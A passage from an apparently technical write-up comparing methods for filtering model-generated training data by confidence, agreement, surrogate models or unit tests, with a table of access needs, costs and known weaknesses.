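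The advantage is greatest on hard tasks. In the earlier example with 200 correct outputs out of 1,000, the confidence filter produced a set that was 47% correct. Unit tests that passed every correct program and 5% of the wrong ones would keep 200 correct programs and 40 wrong ones, so 83% of the set would be correct.

Tests cover only the cases someone thought to include, and a program can pass them for the wrong reasons. A model can also reach a known answer through faulty reasoning, and Llama's reasoning got worse when its training rewarded only the correct choice. The larger limitation is that most writing, such as a summary or a piece of advice, has no test. Selecting data for those tasks requires either a judge's opinion or the model's own confidence.

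### Costs and weaknesses compared

The compute figures below are for a filter that keeps half of the questions and one answer to each, except in the last row. A generation is one complete answer from the model that produces the training data. Scoring one answer per question therefore takes two generations for each example kept.

| Method | Access needed | Cost per kept example | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
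| Mean logprob, for comparison | Output logprobs | 2 generations | Barely separates answers to the same question |
| Self-consistency, 16 samples | Text | 32 generations, or about 3 if 12 of 16 solutions agree and all 12 are kept | Repeated mistakes look certain; answers must be easy to match |
| Discrete semantic entropy, 10 samples | Text and an entailment model | 20 generations plus matching | Scores the question, not the answer; fails on long texts |
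| Verbalized confidence | Text | 2 generations plus a few tokens | Overconfident; depends on the prompt |
| Verbalized confidence and agreement, 2 samples | Text | 4 generations | Untested for choosing among answers to one question |
| Predictor of agreement (BASC, black-box variant) | Text and an open embedding model | 2 generations, after about 1,400 to prepare | Learns consistency, not correctness; needs refitting each round |
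| Classifier on text features, 5 responses | Text and marked answers | 10 generations plus marking | Needs labels from a similar task |
| Open surrogate's probabilities | Text and an open model | 2 generations plus 2 readings by the surrogate | Penalizes unusual correct answers; shares common errors |
| Decision endpoint | Text and a paid service | 2 generations plus about $0.0001 at Jev's price | Sensitive to wording; weak where the judge must derive the answer |
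| Open-weight generator with logprobs | Weights, or a host that returns logprobs | 2 generations | Limited by what the open model can solve |
| Unit tests or known answers | Text and the tests or answers | 5 generations if one output in five passes, plus the cost of the tests | Most tasks have no test; flawed reasoning can pass |
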